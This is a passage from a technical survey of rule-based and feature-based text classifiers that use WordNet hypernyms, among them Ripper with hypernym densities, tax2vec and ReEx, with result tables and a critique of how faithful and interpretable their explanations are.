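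The program does not disambiguate words, but counts every sense of a word as if it were correct. In a ten-word document that contains "poodle" and "dalmatian" once each, both words count towards "dog" at $h=1$, giving it a density of 0.2. "Dalmatian" can also mean a person from Dalmatia, so with no limit on $h$ the synset "person" gets a density of 0.1, even though the document mentions no people. Scott and Matwin expect the correct senses to reinforce each other while the wrong ones stay scattered, with low densities. This is reasonable near the bottom of the hierarchy but works less well higher up, because a synset such as "organism" lies above both "dog" and "person" and counts the right and wrong senses together.

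### From densities to rules

Ripper, a program by William Cohen that learns classification rules, takes the densities as input. *Context-Sensitive Learning Methods for Text Categorization* (Cohen and Singer, 1999) explains how Ripper works when the conditions are plain words. For a news category about Ireland, for instance, Ripper learned to accept a title that contains "ireland", or both "ira" and "killed", or both "ira" and "shot", along with a few similar combinations.

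Ripper builds one rule at a time. It takes the training examples that no rule covers yet and randomly sets a third of them aside. On the other two thirds it starts with an empty rule and keeps adding the condition with the highest information gain, the same measure that the game-playing program EXPLORER uses to choose among hypernyms. It stops when the rule covers no negative examples or when no condition brings any gain. Then it tries cutting conditions off the end of the rule and keeps the version that maximises

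$$\frac{p-n}{p+n}$$

where $p$ and $n$ are the numbers of positive and negative examples the rule covers in the third that was set aside. This removes conditions that only fit accidents of the growing set. Ripper then deletes the examples the finished rule covers and begins the next one.

Ripper measures the bits needed to write down its rules and a list of their mistakes, and stops adding rules once this total is more than 64 bits above the lowest so far. It then goes back over the rules in order. For each one, it grows a new rule from scratch and an extended version of the original, and keeps whichever of the three gives the shortest total description. By default it makes this pass twice.

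With hypernym densities, a condition becomes a threshold, such as a density of "possession" below a certain value. Because Ripper is biased towards short descriptions, it tends to choose a hypernym that can replace a dozen separate words. It can also choose how general the hypernym is. The word "poodle" counts towards both "poodle" and "dog", and Ripper uses whichever separates the training examples better.

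### Results on six tasks

Scott and Matwin tested the method on six pairs of classes: two from Reuters news stories, two from a collection of folk song lyrics, and two from Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups. To estimate the error rate, they split the documents into ten parts, then trained on nine and tested on the tenth, ten times in all. The table gives the percentage of documents that Ripper classified wrongly.

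| Classes | Documents | Bag-of-words | Densities, no limit on h | Densities, best h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| livestock / gold (news) | 224 | 1.75 | 2.38 | 1.75 (h = 0) |
| corn / wheat (news) | 313 | 3.87 | 6.13 | 4.84 (h = 0) |
| murder / marriage (songs) | 424 | 30.23 | 22.04 | 16.00 (h = 9) |
| political / religious (songs) | 432 | 32.64 | 34.45 | 31.04 (h = 4) |
| history / taxes (Usenet) | 249 | 19.92 | 14.36 | 13.11 (h = 9) |
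| microbiology / neuroscience (Usenet) | 280 | 37.86 | 40.00 | 36.43 (h = 2) |

Hypernyms helped a lot on two tasks. At the best height, errors fell by 47% for songs about murder and marriage and by 34% for messages about history and taxes. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because Scott and Matwin tried eleven settings of $h$ and the table shows the one with the lowest error on the test documents. They suggest setting $h$ by cross-validation on the training documents, which would avoid this problem, but they didn't do that for these results. In the column with no limit on $h$, which involves no such choice, errors still fell by about 27% and 28%, a clear improvement. People did much better on the songs, though. When Scott and Matwin classified 200 songs from each of the two song tasks by hand, they got about 1% wrong for murder and marriage and about 4% wrong for politics and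 religion.

The other four tasks show little or no benefit. On the news stories the best height was 0, meaning no hypernyms at all. Scott and Matwin had expected this, since Reuters journalists write concisely with a restricted vocabulary and the class names tend to appear in the stories. For political and religious songs, hypernyms look worse in a control experiment than in the table. Ripper's error was 28.23% when it received only the nouns and verbs as plain words, lower than at any height of generalisation. For the two sciences, densities of nouns and verbs gave an error of 35.00%, also lower than the best result with hypernyms. The differences between these control runs and bag-of-words were not statistically significant, but the runs give no sign that hypernyms helped on these two tasks.

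Scott and Matwin looked into both cases. Many of the political songs used religious language, some of them as parody, and WordNet probably mapped the subtly different words of a gospel hymn and a parody of one to the same synsets. The science messages were full of terms that WordNet 1.5 lacked, including "neuroscientist", "kinase", "HIV" and "retrovirus". Adding the missing words by hand didn't solve the problem, because the hierarchy had so few levels in these fields that a hypernym one or two steps above a specialised term already covered both sciences.

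Later results were less encouraging. The abstract of Scott's master's thesis, *Feature engineering for a symbolic approach to text classification*, describes the results as "mostly negative" and reports that the gains from semantic features on small tasks did not carry over to larger ones. Scott and Matwin (1999), in *Feature Engineering for Text Classification*, found no significant improvement from phrases, synonyms or hypernyms on their own. They did improve the results by combining the votes of several classifiers trained on different representations, but understanding a decision then requires reading several sets of rules and counting the votes, which loses some of the simplicity that made rules attractive. Koirala (2008) compared hypernyms with stemming, which strips word endings, using four learning algorithms. Stemming did better on the larger of two datasets, and the results were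 comparable on the smaller one.

### Whether the rules are easier to understand

The abstract of the 1998 paper also describes the hypernym rules as more comprehensible. The example is a rule for telling the history newsgroup from the tax newsgroup, learned with no limit on $h$:

> possession < 2.9 → history; otherwise → taxes

The hyponyms of "possession" include words like "ownership", "asset" and "liability", which are common in discussions of tax and rare in discussions of history. The threshold of 2.9 is presumably a percentage, since 2.9 occurrences per word would be absurdly high. In a message of average length (166 words), 2.9% is about five occurrences.

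The rule that Ripper learned from the plain words of the same messages has seven alternative conditions. Some test for a single word, such as "century", "great", "survey" or "war". Another combines "tax", "is", "and", "if" and "roth", the last presumably from the name of an American retirement account. This rule made twice as many errors on the test messages as the hypernym rule.

Scott and Matwin did not test whether readers find the "possession" rule easier to follow, though most people would probably agree that it is. They write that a systematic investigation of comprehensibility was beyond the scope of their work, so the claim is their own judgement, illustrated with one split of one dataset. A reader test would look more like the experiments in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), in which crowd workers saw pairs of rules and marked on a five-point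 scale which one they found more plausible. Even such a test would not measure faithfulness. Cohen and Singer make a similar claim for compact rule sets in general, and add that people may more readily accept such a classifier as reasonable. This second claim is about plausibility, and they offer it as a remark rather than a finding.

The evidence that the hypernym rules are stable is somewhat better. In seven of the ten splits, Ripper learned almost the same "possession" rule, and in the other three, "possession" appeared together with other synsets. The bag-of-words rules varied widely from split to split. An explanation that changes whenever a tenth of the documents is removed isn't much use as a description of a class, even if each version is readable.

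For the songs about politics and religion, however, the bag-of-words rules give a better idea of what the songs are like. They relied on "Jesus", "lord" and "soul", while the hypernym rules with no limit on $h$ mostly used abstract synsets like "social group" and "political unit". Scott's thesis is also more cautious than the 1998 paper about which representations produce readable rules. Its abstract says the *syntactic* representations may produce simpler and more comprehensible rules, but mentions only accuracy for the semantic ones.

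The "possession" rule is also limited as an explanation of the class because it contains nothing about history. The classifier assigns a message to the history newsgroup when it has few words for possessions, so it would probably assign a cake recipe there too. The rule still describes accurately how the classifier works. The classifier learned to tell two newsgroups apart, and the history newsgroup was easy to recognise by its scarcity of possession words.

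### Association rules for news stories

Haralambous and Lenca's program learns class association rules, which link a set of words to a class. It keeps the rules whose support and confidence are each above a minimum value. The support is the share of training sentences that contain every word in the set. The confidence is the share of those sentences that belong to the rule's class. If "dog" occurs in 50 sentences and 40 of them come from articles about pets, the rule "dog → pets" has a confidence of 0.8.

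To classify a new document, the classifier finds the most confident rule that matches each sentence. It then adds up these rules' confidences for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. Anyone can trace the decision by listing the chosen rule for each sentence. Reading the whole classifier is harder because it has about 1,000 rules. Haralambous and Lenca adjust the two minimum values to reach that number, which they consider readable.

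The number of possible word combinations grows exponentially with the length of a sentence, so the program first has to discard most of the words. In the version that Haralambous and Lenca combined with hypernyms, it keeps only nouns that are the subject of the sentence's main verb, which usually leaves a single word. It then chooses a sense for that word with a standard disambiguation algorithm and replaces the word with the hypernym $N$ steps up the chain, which they call the hypernym of order $N$. Where a synset has two parents, the program follows the one that is more frequent in a large corpus of British English. If the chain is too short, it leaves the word unchanged.

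The test used 7,000 Reuters stories, 1,000 on each of seven topics. In the table, recall is the percentage of a topic's stories that the classifier found, and precision is the percentage of the stories it assigned to a topic that belonged there.

| Topic | Recall, words | Recall, order 1 | Precision, words | Precision, order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 78.8 | 82.2 | 85.3 | 73.2 |
| International relations | 67.0 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 64.3 |
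| Economy | 70.6 | 72.4 | 73.1 | 66.2 |
| War | 69.9 | 70.4 | 76.3 | 70.7 |
| Domestic politics | 63.2 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 67.7 |
| Crime | 60.4 | 56.0 | 80.8 | 75.4 |
| Labour issues | 58.3 | 49.0 | 87.0 | 82.2 |
| Average | 66.9 | 65.8 | 78.2 | 71.4 |

Recall rose for four topics, most of all for international relations and sports. Precision fell for all seven, enough to lower every topic's F1 score. The average F1 score fell from 71.8 to 67.7, and was 65.5 at order 2. Haralambous and Lenca suggest that sports terms still belong to sport after one step up the hypernym hierarchy, whereas labour terms lose their connection with the subject. They leave open whether the difference comes from WordNet or from the language of the topics.

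The hypernyms may not be the only cause of the loss of precision. To reach 1,000 rules with hypernyms, the program had to lower its minimum confidence from the 60.4% used with plain words to 44.8%, probably because merging words leaves fewer distinct candidates for rules. A rule just above 44.8% points to the wrong topic for more than half of the training sentences it matches. The program also assigned the sentences of a single story to more topics, an average of 1.9 instead of 1.4. A reader who traces a decision will therefore find more conflicting rules with hypernyms, even though each rule uses a more general word.

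Haralambous and Lenca repeated the experiment up to order 12. Average performance got worse for the first few orders, then gradually returned to its level without hypernyms. Few words have that many hypernyms above them, so at the higher orders the program left most words unchanged. The recovery is therefore not evidence in favor of abstract terms.

### Why "poodle" and "dog" do not meet

Part of the problem is that the program moves every word up by the same number of steps. Suppose "poodle" and "dalmatian" are each the subject of ten sentences about pets, and "dog" is the subject of forty. Before the replacement, a rule about "dog" matches forty sentences. Afterwards, "poodle" and "dalmatian" have become "dog", but "dog" has become "canid" (a synonym of "canine"), so the rule about "dog" matches only twenty sentences and a separate rule about "canid" matches the other forty. Going up another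 step doesn't help, because "poodle" becomes "canid" while "dog" becomes "carnivore". Although "dog" is a hypernym of "poodle", the two words stay one step apart all the way up.

If the program replaced the breeds and left "dog" alone, the rule would match all sixty sentences. Scott and Matwin had avoided this problem sixteen years earlier by computing densities that add hypernyms without removing anything. At $h=1$, "poodle", "dalmatian" and "dog" all count towards "dog", so "dog" has sixty occurrences and nobody has to decide whether to replace each word.

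*GrASP* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) presents a more recent library that also adds hypernyms without replacing the word. The library labels each word with its part of speech, its hypernyms and other properties, then searches for sequences of labels that distinguish two sets of texts. It includes hypernyms only up to three levels above the word, to keep out terms like "entity" that are too abstract to understand. One of its patterns consists of a noun, a form of "be" and a word under "outside", which covers both "outside" and "outdoors". In a dataset of sentence pairs, 97% of the sentences that matched this pattern belonged to one of the two classes compared, even without looking at the other sentence in each pair.

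GrASP patterns can also serve as input to another classifier. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) uses them in a logistic regression model, because GrASP has no way to choose a class when a text matches patterns for both. The regression model learns a weight for each pattern without using the class that GrASP assigned to it. A reader therefore needs both the patterns and their weights to understand a prediction.

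### What a faithful rule leaves open

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against taking a model's "inherent interpretability" on trust, citing attention scores, which researchers had treated as a built-in explanation of neural networks until later studies cast doubt on them. The "possession" rule is simple to check, because anyone with the same edition of WordNet can compute the density of a message, compare it with 2.9 and get the classifier's answer every time. The over-generalisation discussed earlier is here in the classifier itself, which the broad label describes correctly. Even if the tax messages never mention ransoms, a history message full of them counts as one about taxes, because WordNet lists "ransom" under "possession".

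The hypernym "possession" may not cover the words a reader expects. WordNet files yachts under vehicles and artifacts, so a message listing somebody's yachts, houses and cars could have a "possession" density close to zero. "Interest" counts because one of its senses is a charge for borrowing money, so a message about "a question of great interest to historians" looks slightly more like one about taxes. The rule is faithful if "possession" means the number that the program computed, but misleading if a reader takes the word in its everyday sense.

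Choosing one sense per word, as Haralambous and Lenca do, removes some of these accidents but introduces others. If the disambiguation program always labels "mouse" as the rodent, a classifier trained on computer articles could learn the rule "rodent → computers". The program would mislabel new articles in the same way, so the rule would still give correct answers and an accuracy test would not reveal the mistake. Such mistakes should be rarer today. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, report that the best language models choose the right WordNet sense from a list of candidates about 95% of the time, compared with 79–83% for the specialised systems of earlier years. On the hard cases, though, three professional lexicographers agreed only moderately, so some words have no settled sense.

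Newer rule classifiers have mostly generalised by means other than hypernyms. *ARISE* (2025) generalises over grammatical structure, for example by replacing words with their parts of speech. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) learns rules in plain English. One rule predicts that a conference will reject a paper if the reviews contain "rejection cues" such as limited novelty, unless the criticisms are fixable and no reviewer recommends rejection. This rule is easier to read than a density threshold, but a person or a model has to decide what counts as a rejection cue. If a language model decides, the text of the rule no longer determines the prediction, and the rule's faithfulness needs testing again.

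None of this carries over to a separately trained neural network. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) notes that self-explanatory models are often limited in complexity, while neural networks often perform better but need a separate method to explain them. One could train Ripper on a network's predictions and measure how often the two agree, which Jacovi and Goldberg call fidelity. But treating high agreement as faithfulness assumes that models with the same predictions use the same reasoning. A network that relied only on the word "tax" might agree with the "possession" rule on nearly every message in the two newsgroups, yet the two would disagree on a message that contained "king's ransom" but not "tax".

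Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues came across a milder version of this problem when they used GrASP to study a translation program. They compared the quarter of sentences it had translated best with the quarter it had translated worst. Several patterns for the well-translated sentences described software instructions, including one with a hypernym that covers both "choose" and "select". The patterns describe which sentences the program translated well, but they don't show whether it treats "choose" and "select" alike. They also led the researchers to discover that the data came from just two sources, product reviews and texts about information technology.

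## tax2vec: hypernyms as features for short texts

A tweet or a short comment contains few words, and some may not appear in the training documents. To compensate, Škrlj, Martinc and colleagues (2019) gave the classifier WordNet hypernyms as extra features in *tax2vec*. Scott and Matwin had used hypernyms instead of words, but tax2vec uses both, so a text about poodles can have one feature for "poodle" and another for "dog". As in the rule classifiers, the classifier itself uses the hypernyms to make its predictions. Because it also uses the words, however, it is hard to tell how much the hypernyms contribute.

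### From words to weighted hypernyms

The program first chooses a sense for each word with the Lesk algorithm, which compares the neighbouring words with the dictionary definition of each sense. Škrlj and colleagues found that looking at only two or three neighbouring words worked reasonably well. The program ignores words that aren't in WordNet, which must include a lot of the slang and misspellings on Twitter.

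From each chosen sense it follows the hypernym links to the root and counts every synset on the way. A text with the nouns "poodle", "dalmatian" and "leash" adds two to the count for "dog" and three to the count for "entity". The hypernyms of all the documents together form a taxonomy of the corpus, and each of them is a candidate feature. The weight of hypernym $t$ in document $D$ is

$$\left(K + (1-K)\,\frac{f_{t,D}}{\max_{t'} f_{t',D}}\right)\log\frac{N}{n_t}$$

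where $f_{t,D}$ is the count of the hypernym in the document, the maximum is the count of the document's most frequent hypernym, $N$ is the number of documents, and $n_t$ is the number of documents in which the hypernym occurs. In the experiments $K$ was 0.5.

Suppose the text above is one of the twenty documents about pets and gardening, eight of which mention dogs. With natural logarithms, the weight of "dog" is $(0.5 + 0.5 \times 2/3) \times \ln(20/8) = 0.76$. "Entity" occurs in all twenty documents, so its logarithm and weight are both 0. The formula thus removes the most general terms without a hand-made list. A hypernym that occurs only once also gets at least half the weight it would have if it were the most frequent in the document. In a long text, the weight therefore depends mostly on whether the hypernym is present, and only weakly on how often it occurs.

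### Four ways to choose a few features

A corpus can produce tens of thousands of hypernyms. The user sets how many to keep, and tax2vec ranks them by one of four heuristics. The simplest keeps the rarest ones, on the theory that they are the most specific to particular documents. Another uses betweenness centrality:

$$BC(t) = \sum_{u \neq v \neq t} \frac{\sigma_{uv}(t)}{\sigma_{uv}}$$

Here $\sigma_{uv}$ is the number of shortest paths between hypernyms $u$ and $v$ in the taxonomy, and $\sigma_{uv}(t)$ is the number of those that pass through $t$. A hypernym that connects many branches scores high. But the results refer to "closeness centrality", which is a different measure, so it isn't clear which of the two produced them.

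The third heuristic is a version of PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. It ranks hypernyms by how much time a random walker spends at each one. The walker starts at one of the hypernyms that the corpus's words map to. At each step, the walker moves to a neighbouring hypernym with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps back to a starting point.

The fourth, mutual information, measures how much knowing whether a hypernym is present tells us about the class. The program rounds every weight to 0 or 1 and computes, for each class,

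$$MI(F,Y) = \sum_{x,y \in \{0,1\}} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where $x$ is the rounded weight and $y$ is 1 for documents of the class. It then adds up the results for all classes. If "dog" is in eight of the ten pet documents and none of the gardening ones, it scores 0.61 bits for the pet class, out of a possible 1.

The rounding removes the most common hypernyms, although Škrlj and colleagues write that it keeps only "well represented" features. With natural logarithms, a hypernym that occurs in more than about 61% of the documents has a weight below 0.5 in every document, so it always rounds to 0. "Animal", which occurs in fifteen of the twenty documents, would drop out. This is probably good for readability, even if unintended.

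All four heuristics run before training, so, like the corpus statistics discussed earlier, they can't reveal what the classifier learned.

### Accuracy with and without hypernyms

The main tests used two linear support vector machines (SVMs), which, like the linear bag-of-words model, compute scores by adding up weighted features. One was built to guess facts about authors from words, word pairs, four-character fragments, word endings and emojis. The other was a generic SVM that did best with 100,000 word features. In the age, gender and personality type tasks, a "document" is all the tweets by one author. The table gives F1 scores in percent with 0, 10 and 1,000 added hypernyms.

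| Task | Classes | Documents | Author SVM, 0 | 10 | 1,000 | Generic SVM, 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 5 | 402 | 41.7 | 44.5 | 36.8 | 42.4 | 50.2 | 37.3 |
| Gender | 2 | 3,600 | 81.4 | 81.5 | 78.3 | 75.1 | 78.1 | 70.1 |
| Personality type | 16 | 8,676 | 68.2 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 51.2 |
| BBC news topic | 5 | 2,225 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 97.2 | 85.1 |
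| Drug effectiveness | 4 | 3,107 | 46.8 | 47.0 | 43.6 | 44.5 | 44.5 | 40.7 |
| Drug side effects | 4 | 3,107 | 50.3 | 50.6 | 46.6 | 46.2 | 46.9 | 42.0 |

Ten hypernyms improved nine of the twelve scores, but five of those gains are smaller than one point. A thousand hypernyms made every score worse. The largest gain, 7.8 points for age, is on the smallest dataset, where each test set had about 40 authors. That is an average of three more correct answers per test set over ten splits. The scores with hypernyms are also from whichever heuristic did best, while the scores without hypernyms involved no such selection.

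The comparison with doc2vec, which represents a document by numbers that have no readable meaning, is more encouraging. Adding ten hypernyms to the author SVM gave a higher score than adding 256 doc2vec numbers on four of the six tasks. Using readable features therefore sacrificed little accuracy compared with using unreadable ones of that period.

In a second experiment, Škrlj and colleagues kept at most ten tweets or paragraphs per document, or a single comment for the drug tasks. They call this few-shot learning but admit the term isn't strictly right, since the number of training documents stayed the same. With 25 hypernyms, the author SVM's score for age rose from 37.8% to 42.9%. On the other five tasks, the best gain for either SVM was 1.2 points. If hypernyms mainly compensate for missing words, they should help more on shorter texts, but the generic SVM's best gain for age fell from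 7.8 points to 1.0 and its gain for gender from 3.0 to 0.8.

Without hypernyms, the scores on the drug tasks are identical in both experiments, which suggests that shortening the documents changed nothing. Yet with 50 hypernyms, the author SVM scored 46.2% for drug effectiveness in the first experiment and 47.4% in the second, so differences of about a point are probably noise.

In *Towards Robust Text Classification with Semantics-Aware Recurrent Neural Architecture*, Škrlj, Kralj and colleagues (2019) tested shorter texts, cut to between 15 and 150 words, and gave a neural network 1,000 hypernyms along with the words in order. The hypernyms helped on Reuters news stories but made little difference for film reviews and for predicting an author's gender. Over all three datasets, the network was not significantly better with hypernyms than without them.

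The program that found this network's hypernyms also treated ambiguous words differently. It kept only the hypernyms that all senses of a word share, without trying to choose a sense. This rules out wrong senses but makes the labels much less specific. "Dalmatian" can be a dog or a person, so its most specific label is "organism". The noun "dog" can also mean a sausage or an andiron, so its most specific label is "physical entity".

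### Very general and very rare hypernyms

Škrlj, Martinc and colleagues also found that hypernym frequencies in the age dataset's tweets roughly follow a power law, as word frequencies do, with a few extremely common hypernyms and many rare ones. General terms are the most common because a hypernym's count includes all of its hyponyms. "Entity" and similar terms belong to one large connected group of nouns. Many small groups are separate from it, including verbs such as "surrender", "yield" and "capitulate".

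Hypernyms at both ends of this distribution make poor labels. "Entity" applies to every document, so the weighting removes it. The thirty rarest hypernyms in the BBC news stories include "salmon", "cake", "plasterboard", "fluoxetine" and "amlodipine besylate", and most of these are no broader than the words a journalist would have written. Five of the thirty concern drugs or blood pressure and may well come from a single article, much as "Matilda" came from a single novel.

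Škrlj and colleagues take the variety of these terms as a sign that they could be useful, and choosing the rarest hypernyms did give the best average rank across the tasks. It's hard to see why, since a hypernym found in one training document will rarely appear in a test document, so ten of them should hardly affect accuracy. The one test that apparently used hypernyms without any words also suggests that they help little. A small neural network given the thirty rarest hypernyms scored 51.1% for gender, close to chance, and 35.3% for news topics.

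Mutual information gives lists that look more like explanations. For the news stories, "tory", "conservative" and "rightist" are associated with politics. But "election" is most strongly associated with entertainment, "movie" with business, and "star topology", a way of wiring a computer network, with politics. "Star topology" probably comes from reading the word "star" in the wrong sense in stories about celebrities. "Topology" is associated with entertainment, which doesn't make sense either, because every document that contains a kind of topology also counts towards "topology". Some of the class names in the published list are probably wrong, but Škrlj and colleagues still mention the link between "marketplace" and entertainment as a finding.

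The list for age has a different problem, which is that all twelve of its entries could be due to chance. The links it draws between "wine" and people aged 35 to 49, and between "hippie" and people aged 25 to 34, sound plausible, but no hypernym in the list has more than 0.02 bits of mutual information with any age group. With 362 training authors, a hypernym unrelated to age would reach that value by chance about once in 650 tries. Among 10,000 candidates, about fifteen would do so for each age group.

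### Credit shared between words and hypernyms

Škrlj and colleagues argue that the features are interpretable because anyone can trace each one back to a single hypernym and inspect it. The features are traceable in this way, but the researchers did not ask readers whether they understood them, or test how much a trained classifier depended on them. They trained separate classifiers with and without hypernyms. Comparing these can show that hypernyms help, but not how much a particular classifier relies on "dog" when it also has "poodle".

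Looking at the classifier's weights seems like an easy way to find out. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026), for example, chose a linear model with 17 features partly because each coefficient can be read directly as a measure of importance. This works badly when features overlap. Suppose the training documents mention only two breeds and the feature "dog" counts both. The part of the score that depends on them is

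$$\theta_{\text{poodle}}\,n_{\text{poodle}} + \theta_{\text{dalmatian}}\,n_{\text{dalmatian}} + \theta_{\text{dog}}\,(n_{\text{poodle}} + n_{\text{dalmatian}})$$

Adding any number to $\theta_{\text{dog}}$ and subtracting it from each of the other two weights leaves every score unchanged, so the training documents alone can't determine how to divide the credit. A standard linear SVM chooses the division with the smallest sum of squared weights, regardless of what the words mean.

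If each mention of either breed should add 1 to the score, the SVM gives "dog" a weight of 2/3 and each breed 1/3. Adding features for "canine" and "carnivore", which have the same counts as "dog" if the documents mention no other carnivores, changes the weights to 2/7 for each of the three hypernyms and 1/7 for each breed. The weight of "dog" drops from 0.67 to 0.29, although the classifier gives these documents the same scores as before.

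The weights can also mislead about what the classifier responds to. Suppose only poodles should raise the score, and dalmatians should have no effect:

| Mentions that should add 1 | Weight of "poodle" | Weight of "dalmatian" | Weight of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodles and dalmatians | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Poodles only | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |

In the second row, "dog" still has a positive weight. Someone who looked only at the hypernyms would over-generalise and conclude that the classifier associates dogs with the class, but a mention of "dalmatian" adds −1/3 + 1/3 = 0. The hypernym weight still matters for a word that never occurred in training, such as "corgi", which has no word weight to cancel it and would add 1/3. The effect of mentioning any word is the sum of the weights of all the features it activates.

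In tax2vec, the overlap is less exact because the program weights words and hypernyms differently. But the credit is split among more features, including word pairs and, in the author SVM, fragments such as "pood". Škrlj and colleagues suggest that a new hypernym can make previously irrelevant features relevant. If they are right, adding "dog" has part of its effect by changing the weights of other features, which a reader of the hypernym list wouldn't see.

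### What followed tax2vec

An overlapping group of authors later built ReEx, which applies hypernyms to explanations of a classifier's predictions without changing the classifier. Two of the tax2vec authors also worked on *FuDoBa* (Koloski, Pollak and colleagues, 2025), which classifies documents by combining text with background knowledge. *FuDoBa* cites tax2vec as earlier work but does not use named hypernyms as features. Its classifier receives three sets of numbers: one from a language model's representation of the text, one from the knowledge base Wikidata, and one from relations that a language model extracts from the documents. A search procedure gives each set a weight between 0 and 1, and these three weights are the interpretable part. They can suggest that background knowledge mattered for a task, but not which concepts mattered, such as "dog".

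Other researchers also use readable features but have a language model write them. *LLM-Based Feature Generation from Text for Interpretable Machine Learning* does this to give rule learners a small number of features, and criticises bag-of-words for "spurious interpretability". *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) has language models compare texts in pairs, then combines their reasons statistically. These features match the accuracy of established methods but are fewer and less redundant, so explanations should split credit among them less.

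*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) comes closer to the test that tax2vec lacks, because it selects features partly by ablation scores, which measure the effect of removing a feature. These scores can still mislead when features overlap. If "dog" and "canine" have identical counts, removing either one and retraining barely reduces accuracy, so both look unimportant even if accuracy depends on keeping one of them.

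## ReEx and OnML: generalising after the model has been explained

Rule learners like Ripper and systems like tax2vec need hypernyms as input from the start, so they don't help explain a classifier that has already been trained. ReEx and OnML do this without changing the classifier. ReEx scores the input features of a finished model and then replaces the top ones with broader terms. OnML groups related words and then scores each group. Both rely on an ontology, a machine-readable network of linked concepts, and WordNet can serve as one.

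An earlier experiment tried to do without scores. In *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017) wanted to shorten descriptions of a neural network by replacing terms like "oak" and "maple" with "tree". They gave a program three pictures labelled as outdoor warehouses, three labelled as indoor warehouses, and a list of the objects in each. The program searched an ontology for descriptions that fit only the outdoor pictures and returned ten, such as having a window, a building, a road or a "land area", or having no ceiling. A classifier might use any of these or none, and there was no network to check, because the labels came with the picture collection and Sarker and colleagues assumed that a network had produced them.

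### From SHAP scores to a list for each class

In *Semantic Reasoning from Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Stepišnik Perdih, Lavrač and Škrlj (2021) built ReEx and tested it on classifiers that sort tissue samples by the activity of their genes. In the experiments, ReEx first keeps the 100 or 5,000 genes that have the most mutual information with the class. It then trains the classifier on nine tenths of the samples, runs SHAP on the remaining tenth, and repeats this until it has explained every sample, so the explanations come from ten slightly different classifiers.

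The program next averages the scores of each feature over the samples of a class that the classifier got right:

$$\bar{\phi}_{i,c} = \frac{1}{|D_c^+|}\sum_{d \in D_c^+}\phi_i(d)$$

Here $\phi_i(d)$ is the SHAP score of feature $i$ in sample $d$, and $D_c^+$ is the set of correctly classified samples of class $c$. Because this is an average and not a variance, a feature that contributes the same amount to every prediction can still rank high. Leaving out wrong predictions probably makes the lists tidier, but it excludes the errors an auditor would most like to understand.

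For each class, the program lowers a threshold in small steps until at least ten features are above it. The experiments used absolute SHAP values, so a gene that strongly lowers the score for a class ranks as high as one that raises it by the same amount. In a text classifier, "tomato" could get into the list for pets because it lowers the score for pets.

Finally, the program maps each gene on the list to its terms in the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of what genes do. A gene has 14.82 terms on average, so ten genes can produce nearly 150 starting terms. The program does not select the role that matters in the tissue being studied, much as Scott and Matwin's program counted every sense of a word.

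ReEx then climbs "part of", "regulates" and "negatively regulates" links as well as "is a kind of" links. Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues included the other three types to see whether the method could run without human choices. As a result, a term can be generalised to a process that it suppresses. The nearest equivalent in WordNet would be to climb part-of links too, which could turn "wheel" into "car".

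### What stops a term from rising

ReEx has two algorithms for generalising terms. The faster one, Selective staircase, looks up the direct parents of every term in a class's list. For each parent, it calculates the share of the other classes' starting terms that lie below it. If the share is no higher than a threshold (0, 0.2 or 0.4 in the experiments), the parent replaces its children in the list. The program repeats this until the lists stop changing. At threshold 0, a term stops being generalised once its parents would cover even one starting term of another class.

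The paper tested ReEx only on gene data, so applying it to words and WordNet is an extension. In an invented example, a classifier separates documents about pets from documents about one other topic, and SHAP ranks "poodle" and "dalmatian" highest for pets. The table shows ReEx's result for these two words at threshold 0.

| Top words for the other topic | Final labels for pets |
|---|---|
| slug, trowel | chordate, domestic animal |
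| tulip, trowel | animal |
| tax, income | physical entity |

In all three cases the breeds become "dog" in the first round, and "dog" then generalises through both of its parents, "canine" and "domestic animal". A slug is an animal but not a chordate, so it blocks "animal". A tulip is an organism but not an animal, so it blocks "organism" but not "animal". Taxes and incomes come under abstract things in WordNet, so they block only "entity". The explanations can therefore differ even if the classifier responds to dogs in exactly the same way each time.

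The lowest common hypernym of the two breeds is "dog", but Selective staircase goes past it to the highest term that doesn't conflict with the other classes. A term can rise without support from any other term, so the method would produce the same three results if "poodle" were the only word on the list. Only the other classes' top features can stop a term from rising, so if the second class is about cats but "siamese" just misses its list, "poodle" can become "carnivore".

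The other algorithm, Ancestry, is more careful in one respect. It takes a term, picks a random partner from the same list, and finds their lowest common ancestor $h$. It accepts the ancestor if

$$r(h) < \frac{w\,k}{2}$$

where $r(h)$ is the share of the other classes' starting terms below $h$, $k$ is the number of steps from $h$ to the nearer of the two terms, and $w$ is a weight set by the user. A lone "poodle" can't rise, and "poodle" with "dalmatian" stops at "dog", because the list then has only one term left.

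But the limit gets looser as $k$ grows. With $w = 0.6$, an ancestor one step up must cover less than 30% of the other classes' starting terms, but an ancestor four steps up may cover all of them, since the limit is then 1.2 and a share can't exceed 1. If the list for pets also contains "leash", the program may pair it with "dog" and accept "whole", which is five steps above "leash" and also covers tulips and trowels. At $w = 3$, the highest weight in the experiments, the limit is already 1.5 after one step, so the rule rejects nothing. Only the lowest weight, 0.000001, effectively forbids overlap between classes. Because the pairing is random, two runs on the same scores can also produce different labels.

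### Nine gene datasets and a measure of generality

The nine datasets have between 32 and 801 samples, 661 to 20,531 genes, and three to five classes. Stepišnik Perdih and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on them (gradient boosting, random forests and support vector machines) and ran ReEx with around 500 combinations of settings. They judged the output by the number of terms left and by a measure of their own, GenQ:

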